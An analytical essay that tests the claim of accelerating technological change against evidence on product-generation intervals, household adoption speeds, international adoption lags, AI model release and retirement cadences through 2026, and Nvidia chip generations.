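A market with only two product generations has a single interval between them, which can't show whether intervals are getting longer or shorter. Excluding such markets leaves seven with any evidence of a trend. In five of these the intervals got longer, while the accelerating-returns argument requires them to get shorter, and none of the seven clearly supported the argument.

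Television shows how launches can become rarer while buyers respond faster.

| Television generation | Launch | Years since previous launch | Years from launch to takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and white | 1939 | – | 8 |
| Electronic colour | 1954 | 15 | 8 |
| Digital | 1998 | 44 | 1 |

The interval between generations nearly tripled, while the time to takeoff fell from eight years to one. Slow buyers account for only part of the eight years, because American factories stopped making televisions for most of the Second World War. The intervals also depend on what counts as a generation. Counting flat screens and 4K sets as separate generations would make the intervals after 1990 much shorter. The researchers counted a new generation when customers got a clear improvement in technology, performance or use, which is a reasonable rule but leaves room for judgement.

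Takeoff did come sooner in most of the other markets. The researchers identified takeoff by a jump in sales, and the size of jump they required depended on the share of potential buyers who already owned the product. Sales had to grow by 600% at 0.1% ownership, but by only 25% at 3.5%. By this measure, time to takeoff shortened from one generation to the next in nine of the twelve markets. It averaged 7.3 years for first generations, 5.6 for second and 2.9 for third.

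This could mean that each generation prepares buyers for the next. Someone who has owned a video recorder hardly needs to learn what a DVD player is for. It could also mean that all products now take off faster, whatever came before them. These explanations are hard to separate within one market because the third generation always arrives later than the first. Comparing markets makes this easier, since one may be launching its first generation in the same year as another launches its third.

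In this comparison, launch year explained the change better than generation number did. For each year later that a product launched, its chance of taking off in any given year, if it hadn't already, was roughly 9% higher. Generation number seemed to help on its own, but once the researchers accounted for launch year, its effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. With only 39 generations, they could have missed a modest effect.

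To explain why calendar time mattered, the researchers suggested that buyers had become richer and better informed, and that manufacturers had learned to cut prices sooner. The price of a video recorder was about $600 in 1972 and $714 in 1976, then fell to $564 in 1977, the year sales took off. The price of DVD players fell from $500 to $250 in their first two years.

One interval that has shortened a lot is the time from a product's launch to its takeoff in sales. It averaged 17 years for products launched before 1940, 3.7 years for those launched from 1940 to 1980, and 1.6 years for those launched after 1980. But this reflects how quickly buyers adopt products more than how quickly inventors develop them. Annual figures can also show little further decline, because they don't distinguish a takeoff in the first month from one in the eleventh. After takeoff, sales grew no faster in later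 generations than in earlier ones, except in steelmaking.

### How long people keep what they buy

More frequent product launches do not necessarily lead owners to replace their products sooner. In Britain, carmakers brought out new or substantially restyled models less than four years apart in the mid-1960s. The gap grew to about seven years in the early 1970s, then fell to about five in the 1990s. Yet the average age of cars rose by about 30% in the decades before 1991, and in many countries it kept rising in the 2000s. One likely reason is that competition made repairs cheaper, so old cars were worth keeping.

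British mobile phone owners kept their phones slightly longer each time until 2002, then replaced them faster from 2003 to 2006. After a two-year pause, they again kept them longer and longer, until at least 2016. During the years of faster replacement, manufacturers introduced built-in cameras and music players, and some phones had poor batteries. Later, many buyers saw little difference between models, and network operators sold longer contracts, which gave customers a reason to wait. Manufacturers launched phones frequently throughout, and for several years after 2012 makers, shops and operators all wanted customers to upgrade sooner, with little success.

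From 1960 to 1973, plant breeders introduced wheat varieties whose disease resistance wore off sooner and sooner. The decline then stopped, and resistance lasted about as long in 1995 as in 1973. Breeders released new varieties every year, while farmers switched about every six years.

Some researchers who followed other consumer goods for five to ten years, however, found that people were replacing them sooner. But a trend measured over so short a period can depend on the starting date. In Britain, for example, people seemed to be replacing their phones sooner from 2002 to 2006, but keeping them longer from 2008 to 2016.

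### AI models since 2020

All of this evidence predates the current generation of AI, in which launches have become more frequent. The table lists the main general-purpose models from three leading developers. It omits smaller models, coding models, and the separate reasoning models that OpenAI sold in 2024 and 2025.

| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 (11 June) | – | – |
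| 2021 | – | – | – |
| 2022 | GPT-3.5, in ChatGPT (30 November) | – | PaLM (4 April) |
| 2023 | GPT-4 (14 March) | Claude (14 March), Claude 2 (11 July), Claude 2.1 (21 November) | PaLM 2 (10 May), Gemini 1.0 Pro (13 December) |
| 2024 | GPT-4o (13 May) | Claude 3 Opus (4 March), 3.5 Sonnet (20 June), upgraded 3.5 Sonnet (22 October) | Gemini 1.5 Pro (15 February) |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 (27 February), GPT-5 (7 August), GPT-5.1 (12 November), GPT-5.2 (11 December) | 3.7 Sonnet (24 February), Opus 4 (22 May), Opus 4.1 (5 August), Opus 4.5 (24 November) | Gemini 2.0 Pro (5 February), 2.5 Pro (25 March), 3 Pro (18 November) |
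| 2026 | GPT-5.4 (5 March), GPT-5.5 (24 April), GPT-5.6 (9 July), GPT-6 (by November) | Opus 4.6 (5 February), Opus 4.7 (16 April), Opus 4.8 (28 May), Fable 5 (9 June), Opus 5 (24 July), Fable 5.1 (1 September), Opus 5.5 (22 September), Fable 5.2 (9 November) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (19 February), 4 Argon (13 October), 4 Carbon (10 November) |

The OpenAI dates for 2026 up to July come from OpenAI's *Changelog*, which records when developers could first use each model. The dates for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 are inferred from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, which lists the earliest date each current model might retire. For every model with a known launch date, that is exactly one year after launch.

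OpenAI took almost 30 months to go from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.6, its releases were 97, 29, 84, 50 and 76 days apart, an average of about 67. Anthropic's releases averaged 114 days apart from the first Claude to Opus 4. From Opus 4 to Opus 5.5, its Opus releases were 75, 111, 73, 70, 42, 57 and 60 days apart, an average of 70.

Google's releases have been much less regular, with gaps of 64, 356, 48, 238, 93, 236 and 28 days between its main Gemini models. But in the summer of 2026 it launched three smaller models, Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash, within 43 days.

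Two of the three firms therefore launch main models much more often than they used to, but their launches don't yet follow the pattern that leads to a Singularity. If each gap between Opus models had been half the one before, starting from 75 days, the seventh would have lasted about a day, but it lasted 60. A slower decline is harder to rule out. If the gaps had shrunk by 10% per launch, the seventh would have been 40 days, and seven irregular gaps aren't enough to distinguish a steady decline like that from gaps that shortened in 2025 and then settled at about two months. OpenAI's gaps since GPT-5 show no clear decline.

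Bayus's composition effect also appears here. Counting the Fable models lowers Anthropic's average gap since Opus 4 from 70 days to 54. The average falls because Fable is a second, separate line of larger models, which Anthropic introduced in June 2026. Fable's own gaps were 84 and 69 days.

### How long AI models stay on sale

Bayus's measure, the time from introduction to withdrawal, gives a clearer result. The four main Claude models from 2023 with known launch dates stayed on sale for an average of 20 months, and the six from 2024 for 18. Anthropic has retired or set retirement dates for six of the seven from 2025, and those six average 13 months. The seventh, Haiku 4.5, was still on sale after more than 13 months, so truncation can explain very little of the decline. Unlike the desktop computer makers, Anthropic has shortened the lives of products in its own line.

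OpenAI seems to have done the same. Under the shutdown dates it has announced for developers, GPT-4o will have lasted 32 months, GPT-4.1 21 months, GPT-5 16 months and GPT-5.1 17 months. These figures are less reliable because they leave out recent models with no shutdown date, which may last longer.

Model lifetimes may not fall much further, at least under present policies. Anthropic tentatively plans to keep each current Claude model available for at least a year after launch, and OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before withdrawing a generally available model. Businesses that build software on a model have to test a replacement before they switch. That constraint resembles von Neumann's point that human habits fix many time scales, however fast machines become. Because a new Opus model came out about every two months and each lasted just over a year, customers in early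 December 2026 could choose among six Opus models.

### Why version numbers are a poor unit

Counting only whole version numbers, instead of including the frequent small updates, makes the measurement worse, because the time between generations then depends on which firm one looks at.

| Developer | Versions | Months between them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3, 4, 5, 6 | 33, 29, at most 15 |
| Anthropic | Claude 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4, 8, 15, 13 |
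| Google | Gemini 1, 2, 3, 4 | 14, 9, 11 |

OpenAI's generations seem to be coming faster, Anthropic's slowed before levelling off, and Google's show no clear trend. Yet the three firms compete for the same customers with similar technology, and their systems improved over the same years. They differ mostly in how they number their systems. A firm can call a large advance 4.5 or a small one 5, and it has commercial reasons for either choice.

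Version numbers also don't show how much of a model is new. Google developed Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon as new foundation models, not as modifications of older ones. In the almost eleven months between them, it released thirteen other numbered or named versions. Gemini 3.6 Flash built on 3.5, 3.7 on 3.6, and 3.8 on 3.7. Each may have been useful, but together they resemble a car's yearly changes more than the move from black-and-white to colour television. Software firms can also release partial progress more easily than carmakers can, since a new AI model needs no factory tooling or stock in shops.

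Nvidia, whose chips train and run most large AI models, distinguishes generations from updates unusually clearly. It introduced its Ampere chips for data centres in May 2020, Hopper in March 2022 and Blackwell in March 2024. It announced the launch of its Rubin platform on 5 January 2026 (NVIDIA, 2026). The intervals are 22, 24 and 22 months, so new architectures have not been coming faster.

In 2024 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors that the company was on "a one-year rhythm", which Wccftech's *NVIDIA Accelerates GPU, CPU, & AI Platform Roadmap* reported as a change from two-year cycles. Both descriptions are fair, because in March 2026 the company still planned a new architecture every couple of years and an updated chip family every year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026). For example, the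 Blackwell B300 is an improved B200, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin GPUs in 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027* (2025) shows the same plan for Rubin.

The dates are also imprecise. Nvidia announced Blackwell in 2024 but did not have the B200 in full production until around March 2025. The Next Platform's *Nvidia Draws GPU System Roadmap Out To 2028* calls the timings on the company's chart "a bit slippery, and intentionally so". Nvidia launched Rubin in January 2026, while The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia* expected volume shipments in the second half of the year. Measuring from one product's announcement to the next product's delivery can lengthen an interval by several months, and measuring from delivery to the next announcement can shorten it.

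A fixed step in performance would be a better unit than a product generation. An analyst would choose a test and a step, such as a doubling of speed, and record when a product on sale first passed each step. The time between those dates would mean the same thing for every firm, however many products it launched. Generations of computer memory chips were long close to fixed steps, because each main generation held four times as many bits as the last.

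Nvidia's recent chips improved by very different amounts from one release to the next, which simply counting releases would hide. For calculations with very short, four-bit numbers, which many AI systems can use, the B200 performs 10 quadrillion operations a second, the B300 15 quadrillion and Rubin 50 quadrillion. Speed therefore rose by half in the first yearly update and more than tripled in the next. From the B200 to Rubin, it rose fivefold in the 22 months between announcements, doubling about every nine and a half months. These figures cover only one kind of calculation, and a buyer whose work is limited by memory would see a smaller gain.

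Such a step is harder to find for AI models. A new model may be much better at programming and barely better at writing, and a test stops distinguishing between models once they get nearly everything right. If models took fixed steps at ever shorter intervals, that would be evidence that improvement is accelerating. Two-month gaps between launches show only how often models are replaced, and are compatible with improvement that is speeding up, steady or slowing down.

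### Steel

Other industries still have long cycles. Pae and Lehmann (2003), in *Multigeneration Innovation Diffusion*, compared 45 technologies in 15 industries and found intervals ranging from two years for memory chips to more than 30 for steelmaking. They also found that buyers adopted a new generation more slowly when it followed a long interval, though other marketing researchers have contested this result.

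Steelmakers first used the basic oxygen furnace commercially in 1952, and it still produces about 70% of the world's steel. Seventy years of technical progress, including faster computers, have not given the industry a reason to replace it quickly. A steelworks costs billions of dollars and can run for decades, so an owner will scrap a working plant only if a better process saves a great deal of money. Makers of AI models don't face this obstacle, because a model is a file of numbers that they can replace with another file.

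The long life of steelworks is consistent with Kurzweil's narrower law of 2024, which covers only information technologies, but it fits poorly with his original law, which covered all technology. Releasing a new AI model every two months does not by itself shorten the life of a steelworks, though AI might eventually help engineers design better furnaces and build them more cheaply.

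## How fast households take up new products

Buyers, rather than the makers who launch a product, decide how quickly it spreads. The best-known evidence that buyers are getting quicker is "Mass Use of Inventions", a chart in Kurzweil's 2005 book that shows how many years each invention took to reach a quarter of the American population. Kurzweil (2006) gave half a century for the telephone and seven years for the Web, and called the trend "better than exponential". Many people who never read the book have seen some version of the chart. DeSilver (2014), in *Chart of the Week*, showed Pew Research Center readers one that *The Economist* had drawn from the data on the book's website.

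*The Economy at Light Speed* (Cox and Alm, 1996), an essay for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, gives an earlier list of how long products took to reach a quarter of the population. It puts the telephone at 35 years, not half a century. In order of starting date, from 1873 to 1991, its figures are 46 years for electricity, 35 for the telephone, 55 for the car, 64 for the aeroplane, 22 for radio, 26 for television, 34 for the video recorder, 30 for the microwave oven, 16 for the personal computer, 13 for the mobile phone and seven for the Internet.

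The last three figures are the lowest, but the earlier ones do not fall steadily. Radio, which Cox and Alm date to 1906, spread faster than any of the next three products. A compiler could make the series fall steadily by leaving out the car, the aeroplane, the video recorder and the microwave, and counting radio from 1897, when Guglielmo Marconi founded his wireless company. The series would then be 46, 35, 31, 26, 16, 13, 7.

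### When the clock starts

Cox and Alm count from the year of invention, but it is often unclear which year that is. Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999), in *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion*, date both the invention and the launch of 32 products. They use the last patent the inventors filed before launch as the date of invention, and the first year of substantial sales as the date of launch. Six of these products are also on Cox and Alm's list, so one can recalculate how long each took to reach a quarter of the population, starting from either date.

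| Product | Reached a quarter | Years, by Cox and Alm's count | Years from invention | Years from launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | 1928 | 22 | 18 | 6 |
| Television | 1952 | 26 | 25 | 13 |
| Microwave oven | 1983 | 30 | 38 | 28 |
| Video recorder | 1986 | 34 | 28 | 11 |
| Personal computer | 1991 | 16 | 29 | 16 |
| Mobile phone | 1996 | 13 | 26 | 13 |

Neither of the recalculated columns shows a downward trend. The mobile phone took longer than radio or television when measured from invention, and radio was the fastest of the six when measured from launch. Cox and Alm's figures make the computer and the mobile phone look faster than radio, television and the video recorder because they count the first two from launch, but the other three from dates even earlier than Kohli and colleagues' dates of invention. The microwave was slow whichever date one uses.

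Cox and Alm noticed that the video recorder and the microwave did not fit the pattern. In a footnote, they moved the starting date for both to 1971, the year of the microchip, which cut each product's time to 15 years. Their reason was that chips made both products cheaper, but one could find a similar reason to move almost any product's starting date. For example, counting from Ford's Model T in 1908 would cut the car's time from 55 years to 33.

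The seven-year figure for the Internet also depends on the starting point. DeSilver notes that the Web became available outside CERN, the European physics laboratory, in August 1991, and seven years from then is 1998. Computers had been exchanging data over the Internet's forerunner since 1969, so counting from that year would give 29 years. Cox and Alm were writing before 1998, so they must have projected their figure.

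The data are also truncated, because a list compiled in 1996 can't include a product from 1983 that took more than 13 years to reach a quarter of the population. The mobile phone, introduced in 1983, took exactly 13 years.

### Where the clock stops

The measured speed of adoption also depends on the end point chosen. Tech Brew's *Tech adoption rates keep getting steeper* (2019) reports that going from about 10% to 90% of American households took 74 years for the car, 66 for the telephone, 54 for the stove and 19 for colour television. Car ownership rose from 10% to about 60% in roughly the first fifteen of those 74 years, so a chart that stopped at 60% would make the car's adoption look as fast as a modern product's. Cox and Alm count vehicles per person instead of households with a car, and by that measure the car did not reach a quarter until 1941.

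Some lists use different end points, or even different starting points, for different products. P2P Foundation's *Technology Adoption Statistics Show Acceleration over Time* lists 129 years for the toilet to reach every household and 78 years for the car to reach its peak. It then lists 25 years for the mobile phone to go from 10% to 96%, 24 years for the computer to go from 20% to 89%, and 23 years for the Internet to go from 10% to 88%. Starting the newer products at 10% or 20% leaves out their slow early years. Even so, all three took longer than colour television, which took 19 years, though mobile phone adoption rose by a slightly larger amount.

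In *Technological acceleration*, an extract from the book *Where Good Ideas Come From*, Johnson uses television to argue that acceleration is "hardly a universal law". Colour television took ten years to go from the fringes to the mainstream, and high-definition television took just as long four decades later. Johnson finds a similar pattern in AM radio, video recorders, DVD players, mobile phones and personal computers, and calls it the 10/10 rule because a new platform takes a decade to build and another to find a mass audience.

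Johnson's examples are all successful products, and he doesn't say what share of households counts as "mainstream". The decade he gives for colour television can't start at its 1954 launch, since sales took off only eight years later and few households owned a set by 1964. With dates this rough, we could miss a modest increase in speed, but hardly the sixteenfold increase that doubling every ten years for four decades would produce.

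### Measuring speed with a logistic curve

Researchers can avoid arguments about the date of invention by measuring how quickly a product climbs from one level of ownership to another. They usually fit a logistic curve. If y is ownership as a share of its ceiling, the curve is

y = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(t − m)))

where m is the year in which ownership reaches half of the ceiling, and b is the slope. The same equation can be written as

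ln[y / (1 − y)] = b(t − m)

The expression in square brackets is the ratio of owners to future owners, and its natural logarithm rises by b every year. The ratio is 1 to 9 at 10% of the ceiling and 9 to 1 at 90%, an 81-fold increase. The climb from 10% to 90% therefore takes ln(81)/b years, or about 4.39/b. That is about 11 years when the slope b is 0.4 and 5.5 years when it is 0.8.

*Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (2017) describes a similar alternative to the logistic curve, the Gompertz curve, which grows fastest at an earlier stage than the logistic curve does.

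A bigger difficulty is that nobody knows the ceiling while ownership is still rising. Suppose a product with a slope of 0.4 will eventually reach 80% of households, but an analyst with only the early figures puts the ceiling at 40%. The analyst will measure the climb from 4% to 36%, which takes about seven years, instead of the climb from 8% to 72%, which takes eleven. Sood and Van den Bulte (2016) warn in *Wider Gaps in a Flatter World?* that such biases are larger when the records are short. Recent products have the shortest records, so their uptake can look faster than it is.

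### Thirty-one household products

*New Product Diffusion Acceleration* (Van den Bulte, 2000) is the most informative study of product adoption by American households. It covers 31 electrical household durables, such as televisions and video recorders, from 1923 to 1996. Van den Bulte analysed all the products in a single model, which estimated the ceilings and slopes of their adoption curves together. The model allowed the speed of adoption to vary within a product's history as well as between products.

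The average slope was about 0.48, which means a product took roughly nine years to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. The slope rose by about 0.09 per decade. A product that reached 5% of households in 1946 took an estimated 13.8 years to cover that range, compared with 6.9 years for one that reached 5% in 1980. Diffusion speed therefore doubled in 34 years, growing by about 2% a year.

That is a sizeable acceleration, but it is far slower than Kurzweil's paradigm shift rate. If diffusion speed had doubled every ten years, the diffusion time of 13.8 years in 1946 would have fallen to 1.3 years by 1980. A slope that gains 0.09 each decade is growing linearly rather than exponentially, so its percentage growth falls, from 28% a decade in 1946 to 14% in 1980. Thirty-one products are probably too few to establish whether the growth was linear or exponential, but they give no sign that the growth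 rate itself was rising.

Van den Bulte then found that unemployment, demographic change, rising purchasing power and the kinds of products on sale could explain almost all the variation in speed. Once he had accounted for these, no trend was left. He concluded that there was no need to assume people's tastes or values had changed.

The mix of products changed in ways that raised the average speed of adoption. Personal computers and video recorders, which had several competing standards early on, spread faster than other products once they had reached 5% of households. Products like these appear only late in the data, so their effect on the average is a composition effect. Products that needed expensive infrastructure, such as radio, television and the mobile phone, also spread faster after 5%. Much of this infrastructure has to be built before many people can use the product, so the delay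 comes mostly before 5%.

### What it means for income to explain the trend

If people buy new products sooner because they have more money, the speed of adoption depends on how fast they get richer. American output per person also roughly doubled between 1946 and 1980, so adoption did not outpace the economy. If income drives adoption, high unemployment should slow it even while technology is advancing rapidly. Kurzweil instead treats faster adoption as one sign of a general acceleration in technology.

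Kurzweil could reply that technology made the buyers richer. If better technology raises incomes, and higher incomes speed up adoption, then a statistical adjustment for income removes part of technology's effect. This reply is reasonable, and Van den Bulte's result can't refute it. But it makes faster adoption a by-product of economic growth instead of separate evidence for a law of accelerating returns. Anyone who expects adoption to speed up at a rising rate would first have to show that incomes will do the same.

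The finding that no trend remains is also less secure than it sounds. Purchasing power rises in most years, so its effect is hard to separate from that of anything else that rises over time, such as better advertising or easier credit. The effect of unemployment is easier to isolate because unemployment goes up and down. With 31 products, the analysis could easily have missed a small independent acceleration.

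### The dispute over Bayus's earlier result

Eight years before Van den Bulte's study, Bayus looked for the same trend in home appliances and found that products introduced later did not spread faster.

Bayus used the Bass model, which marketing researchers often fit to sales of new products. In this model, the chance that a remaining future buyer buys at a given moment is p + qF, where F is the share of eventual buyers who already own the product, p measures how readily people buy without influence from owners, and q measures how strongly owners influence everyone else. Sales peak ln(q/p)/(p + q) years after launch, and Bayus used this time as a measure of speed.

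Van den Bulte thought the methods of earlier studies had several weaknesses, and preferred the logistic slope because it is unambiguously related to the time between two levels of ownership. The time to peak sales can get longer even when the time between two levels gets shorter. For example, if p is 0.01 and q is 0.4, sales peak after nine years, and ownership takes about ten years to climb from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. If p drops to 0.001 and q rises to 0.5, sales peak more than three years later, but the climb takes only about nine years.

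Measuring the time to peak sales also requires a launch date. Sood and Van den Bulte point out that three earlier studies of American microwave ovens used three different launch dates, up to 11 years apart. Errors of that size could hide a trend. Records also tend to start longer after launch for older products. In Kohli and colleagues' data, for example, vacuum cleaners went on sale in 1908 but the sales figures start in 1922, whereas both dates for calculators are 1972. Treating the first year of data as the launch would make the vacuum cleaner's time to peak sales look 14 years shorter than it was.

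Short records bias the results the other way, by making recent products look faster. This bias can't explain why Bayus found no acceleration, and it may have inflated the acceleration that others found. Van den Bulte's 2000 study relied on estimated ceilings, which he and Sood later avoided because of this bias. Still, in a study he co-wrote in 2002, Bayus concluded that diffusion in the United States had accelerated. The evidence now favours some acceleration among American households, though its size is uncertain.

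### From finished product to substantial sales

Kohli and colleagues studied an earlier interval, the years between a product's completion and its first substantial sales, which they call incubation time. It averaged 8.3 years for their 32 products, with a median of seven. It was less than a year for the electric carving knife and 23 years for the dishwasher.

Incubation time had not become shorter. Its correlation with the year of launch was practically zero (0.02). Even some of the best-known digital products had long incubation times, with 13 years for both the personal computer and the mobile phone and 14 for the CD player. The researchers thought that products took longer when they were useful only with other products, as a video recorder needs tapes, or when people had to change their habits.

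The dates of invention are debatable, and random errors in them would push any correlation towards zero. The sample also contains only products that succeeded. But a large decline would probably have shown up anyway, and nothing obvious in the accelerating-returns argument exempts this interval.

The time from launch to peak sales did fall, with a correlation of −0.61. The calculation exaggerates this decline because it leaves out the personal computer, the video recorder, the CD player and the mobile phone, whose sales had not yet peaked when the data ended in 1992. The five products launched between 1971 and 1975 whose sales had peaked took an average of 8.8 years. Adding the computer and the video recorder, which had each gone 17 years without peaking, raises the average to at least 11. That is still well below the 25 years that products launched before 1925 took, so much of the decline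 is probably real. The decline also fits the falling time to takeoff in the marketing studies of product generations.

### Eighty-six countries

Sood and Van den Bulte extended the question beyond the United States, using data on 15 consumer durables in 86 countries from 1977 to 2010. They tracked 848 cases of one product spreading in one country. They measured how long ownership took to rise from 1% of all households to 10%, and from 1% to 50%, so that they didn't have to rely on launch dates or estimated ceilings on ownership.

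They calculated yearly shares, as Bayus had done with desktop computers. For each year, they took the paths still below a threshold and calculated the share that crossed it, so products that never reached 50% also counted. Their main models also allowed for permanent differences between products and between countries, so a growing number of mobile phones in the data could not create a trend by itself.

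Diffusion had accelerated, most clearly after 2000, and the acceleration was clearer in the time to 50% adoption than in the time to 10%. Results for the years before 2000 varied between models. Unlike Van den Bulte's earlier study, this one found that income could not account for the whole trend, since adjusting for income growth and inequality made little difference to the acceleration after 2000.

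Adoption can appear to accelerate even if no product spreads faster than its predecessors did. A product that has been spreading for eight years is usually more likely to reach 50% adoption in the next year than one that has just started, so as more products in the data get to that stage, more of them reach 50% each year. When Sood and Van den Bulte allowed for this in their simplest models, the acceleration to 10% disappeared, but most of the evidence for acceleration to 50% remained.

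They also grouped the paths by the year in which each product had reached 1% of households. This grouping comes closest to Kurzweil's comparison of older and newer inventions, and it showed weak signs of acceleration. Households seem to have bought all kinds of products faster after 2000, including ones that had been on sale for years, which is different from each new invention spreading faster than the last.

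The acceleration was also uneven. The gap between rich and poor countries widened in how fast products reached half of all households, but not in how fast they reached the first tenth. In India, no product in the data went from 1% to 50% of households during the period. Growing incomes did not appear to make refrigerators, washing machines and other home appliances spread faster, and may have slowed them. The data did not include the world's poorest countries.

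*Investigating international new product diffusion speed* (Hartman, Mallick and Talukdar, 2012), a smaller study, followed four products in 31 countries. It found two periods with different trends in diffusion speed, and no uniform acceleration.

### Smartphones and later products

The smartphone is an obvious test of whether the trend continued. Asymco's *Seeing What's Next* (2013) projected that American smartphones would reach 90% of their available audience by August 2016, eight years after they had reached 10%. That is fast by historical standards, but if diffusion speed had kept doubling every 34 years, as in Van den Bulte's trend, a product that reached 10% in 2008 would have needed only about four years to reach 90%.

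The smartphone may also have missed the projection. Tech Brew reported at the end of 2019 that ownership was only approaching 85%, even among urban and suburban Americans. The two figures are not quite comparable, because Asymco's "available audience" may exclude people who would never buy a smartphone, in which case fewer buyers would be needed to reach a given percentage.

*The Internet as Quantitative Social Science Platform* (2017) estimates that the Internet took an average of 16.1 years to go from 1% to 99% of its ceiling within a country, compared with about 100 years for steam power and 60 for electrification. On a logistic curve, that is equivalent to about 7.7 years from 10% to 90%, slightly slower than Van den Bulte's estimate for an American household product in 1980. The comparison is loose because the study measures network addresses per person, not household ownership.

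According to the World Economic Forum (2018), tablet computers went from almost no adoption to 50% in about five years. It suggests that modern products spread quickly partly because they need less new infrastructure than water pipes or telephone lines did. Generative AI has the same advantage because people can use it on phones and computers they already own.

However, newer products do not always spread faster than older ones. Smart speakers came after both smartphones and tablets but spread more slowly than either, according to *Smart speaker adoption diverges from smartphones but that's okay* (2022). A smartphone can do almost everything a smart speaker can, and most people who might want a speaker already own a smartphone.

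## Arrival of a technology and depth of its use, from the telegraph to generative AI

A technology can reach a country long before most people there use it much. A single telephone line from a capital to its port means the telephone has arrived, even if nobody else can make a call for decades. Economists who compare countries therefore try to measure the adoption lag, the time between invention and arrival, separately from the intensity of use afterwards.

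*The Intensive Margin of Technology Adoption* plots landline telephone calls relative to national output for six countries, including the United States, Japan, Malawi and Burkina Faso. The countries' curves look roughly like copies of one another, shifted to the right where telephones arrived later and down where they were used less. This suggests a way to separate when a technology arrives from how much it is used.

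### Dating an arrival from the shape of a curve

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. Records seldom give the year when a country got its first lorry or telegraph line, and yearly totals often begin well after that year. Comin and Hobijn therefore inferred it from how quickly later growth slowed down.

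Comin and Hobijn (2008), in an earlier draft under the same title, wrote the curve as

m = β₁ + y + β₂t + β₃[(μ − 1) ln(t − T) − (1 − α)(y − l)] + ε

Here m is the logarithm of the amount in use, such as the number of cars, t is the year, and ε is the error. T is the year of arrival, so the adoption lag is T minus the year of invention. The logarithm of national income, y, allows for larger economies using more of most things, and y − l, the logarithm of income per person, allows for the cost of higher wages. β₂ sets a steady trend and β₃ sets how sharply the curve bends. Comin and Hobijn estimated both from American data and assumed they were the same everywhere. They took μ (1.3) and α (0.3) from other research. The constant β₁ differs between countries and moves each country's whole curve up or down.

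The year of arrival affects the curve only through ln(t − T), which adds β₃(μ − 1)/(t − T) to yearly growth. If β₃(μ − 1) equals 1, yearly growth in use is about 10 percentage points above the trend ten years after arrival, but only 2 points above it after 50 years. A researcher who sees the extra 10 points can infer that the technology arrived about ten years ago, even without records from that time. A country that uses half as much every year has the same growth rate, but its β₁ is lower by ln 2, or about 0.69.

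The two kinds of shift also have different long-run effects. The table compares two countries with a third that has the same income, received the technology in 1900 and uses it fully.

| Country | Use in 1950 | Use in 1990 | Use in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology arrives in 1940, full use | 20% | 56% | 80% |
| Technology arrives in 1900, half use | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Lateness matters less and less as time passes, but low use costs the country as much in 2100 as in 1950.

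Countries differed both in when they adopted steam and motor ships and in how intensively they used them. Comin and Hobijn date the ships' arrival to 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. Measured from 1788, when an American inventor patented a steamboat, the lag was 25 years in the United States and 113 in Japan. Japan adopted the ships later than Argentina but used them more intensively.

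These dates are inferred, and for 394 of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology with enough data, the method put the arrival more than ten years before the invention. Often the records were too noisy or started too late to show a bend in the curve. In some African countries, decolonization or civil war had disrupted the usual pattern. After also dropping imprecise estimates, Comin and Hobijn kept 836 combinations, about two thirds. Even a precise estimate reflects the curve's overall shape and need not match the year the technology first reached the country.

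### Lags have shortened, but slowly

The average lag between a technology's invention and its arrival is 45 years in the published paper and 47 in the 2008 draft. In the draft, the lag shrank by 4.3 years for each decade later that a technology was invented. This rate was almost the same before and after 1950, so lags were already shrinking long before computers or post-war globalization.

Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, extended the method to 25 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 42 years, ranging from 130 years for mechanized cotton spindles, which date from 1779, to six for the Internet, which they date from 1983. For each year later that a technology was invented, the lag was 0.76% shorter in Western countries and 1.06% shorter elsewhere. The gap between when richer and poorer countries received new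 technologies was therefore narrowing.

Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), economists at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, have since added mobile networks, solar power, wind power and electric cars. Their paper, *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, covers 31 technologies in 139 countries and reports an average lag of 41 years. They write in the abstract that lags fell from 50 years before 1950 to 15 after 2000, but their detailed results do not support the second figure. Only two of the technologies date from after 2000, third-generation (3G) and fourth-generation (4G) mobile networks, and their average lags are seven and two years. The average of all the usable estimates is about 55 years for technologies from before 1950 and 17 for those from 1950 onwards, which may be the comparison they intended.

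By any of these figures, adoption lags have fallen substantially, but much more slowly than Kurzweil's paradigm shift rate, which would halve intervals every ten years. At Comin and Mestieri's rates, the lags halve about every 91 years in Western countries and every 65 years elsewhere.

Fink and colleagues found one rate close to Kurzweil's. For technologies from after 1990, lags fell by 5.7% a year, which would halve them in about 12 years. But this estimate comes entirely from three successive generations of mobile network. Operators could reuse many of their masts and much of their experience, and customers already knew what a mobile phone was for, so the estimate is weak evidence about technology in general.

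An adoption lag also can't fall below zero. If it started at six years for the Internet and kept falling by 4.3 years a decade, it would reach zero for technologies invented in the late 1990s, and every country would receive those technologies as soon as they existed. Shorter lags mean that inventions reach other countries sooner, but they don't show that inventors produce the next technology any sooner.

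### Whether the data exaggerate the fall

Truncation could produce some of this trend. Comin and Hobijn's data end in 2003, 20 years after their date for the Internet, so no country could show a 50-year lag for the Internet, as many did for electricity. A fairer test compares the share of countries that received each technology within 20 years.

Fink and colleagues estimate that almost all of the 63 countries with a usable figure for personal computers had them within 20 years of 1973. Only about a tenth of the 73 countries with a figure for electricity got it that quickly. The countries without figures may have been slower, but even if all of them were late for both technologies, 45% of the 139 countries would have received computers within 20 years and only about 5% would have received electricity. Truncation may make the decline look steeper than it was, but it is unlikely to explain a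 gap that wide.

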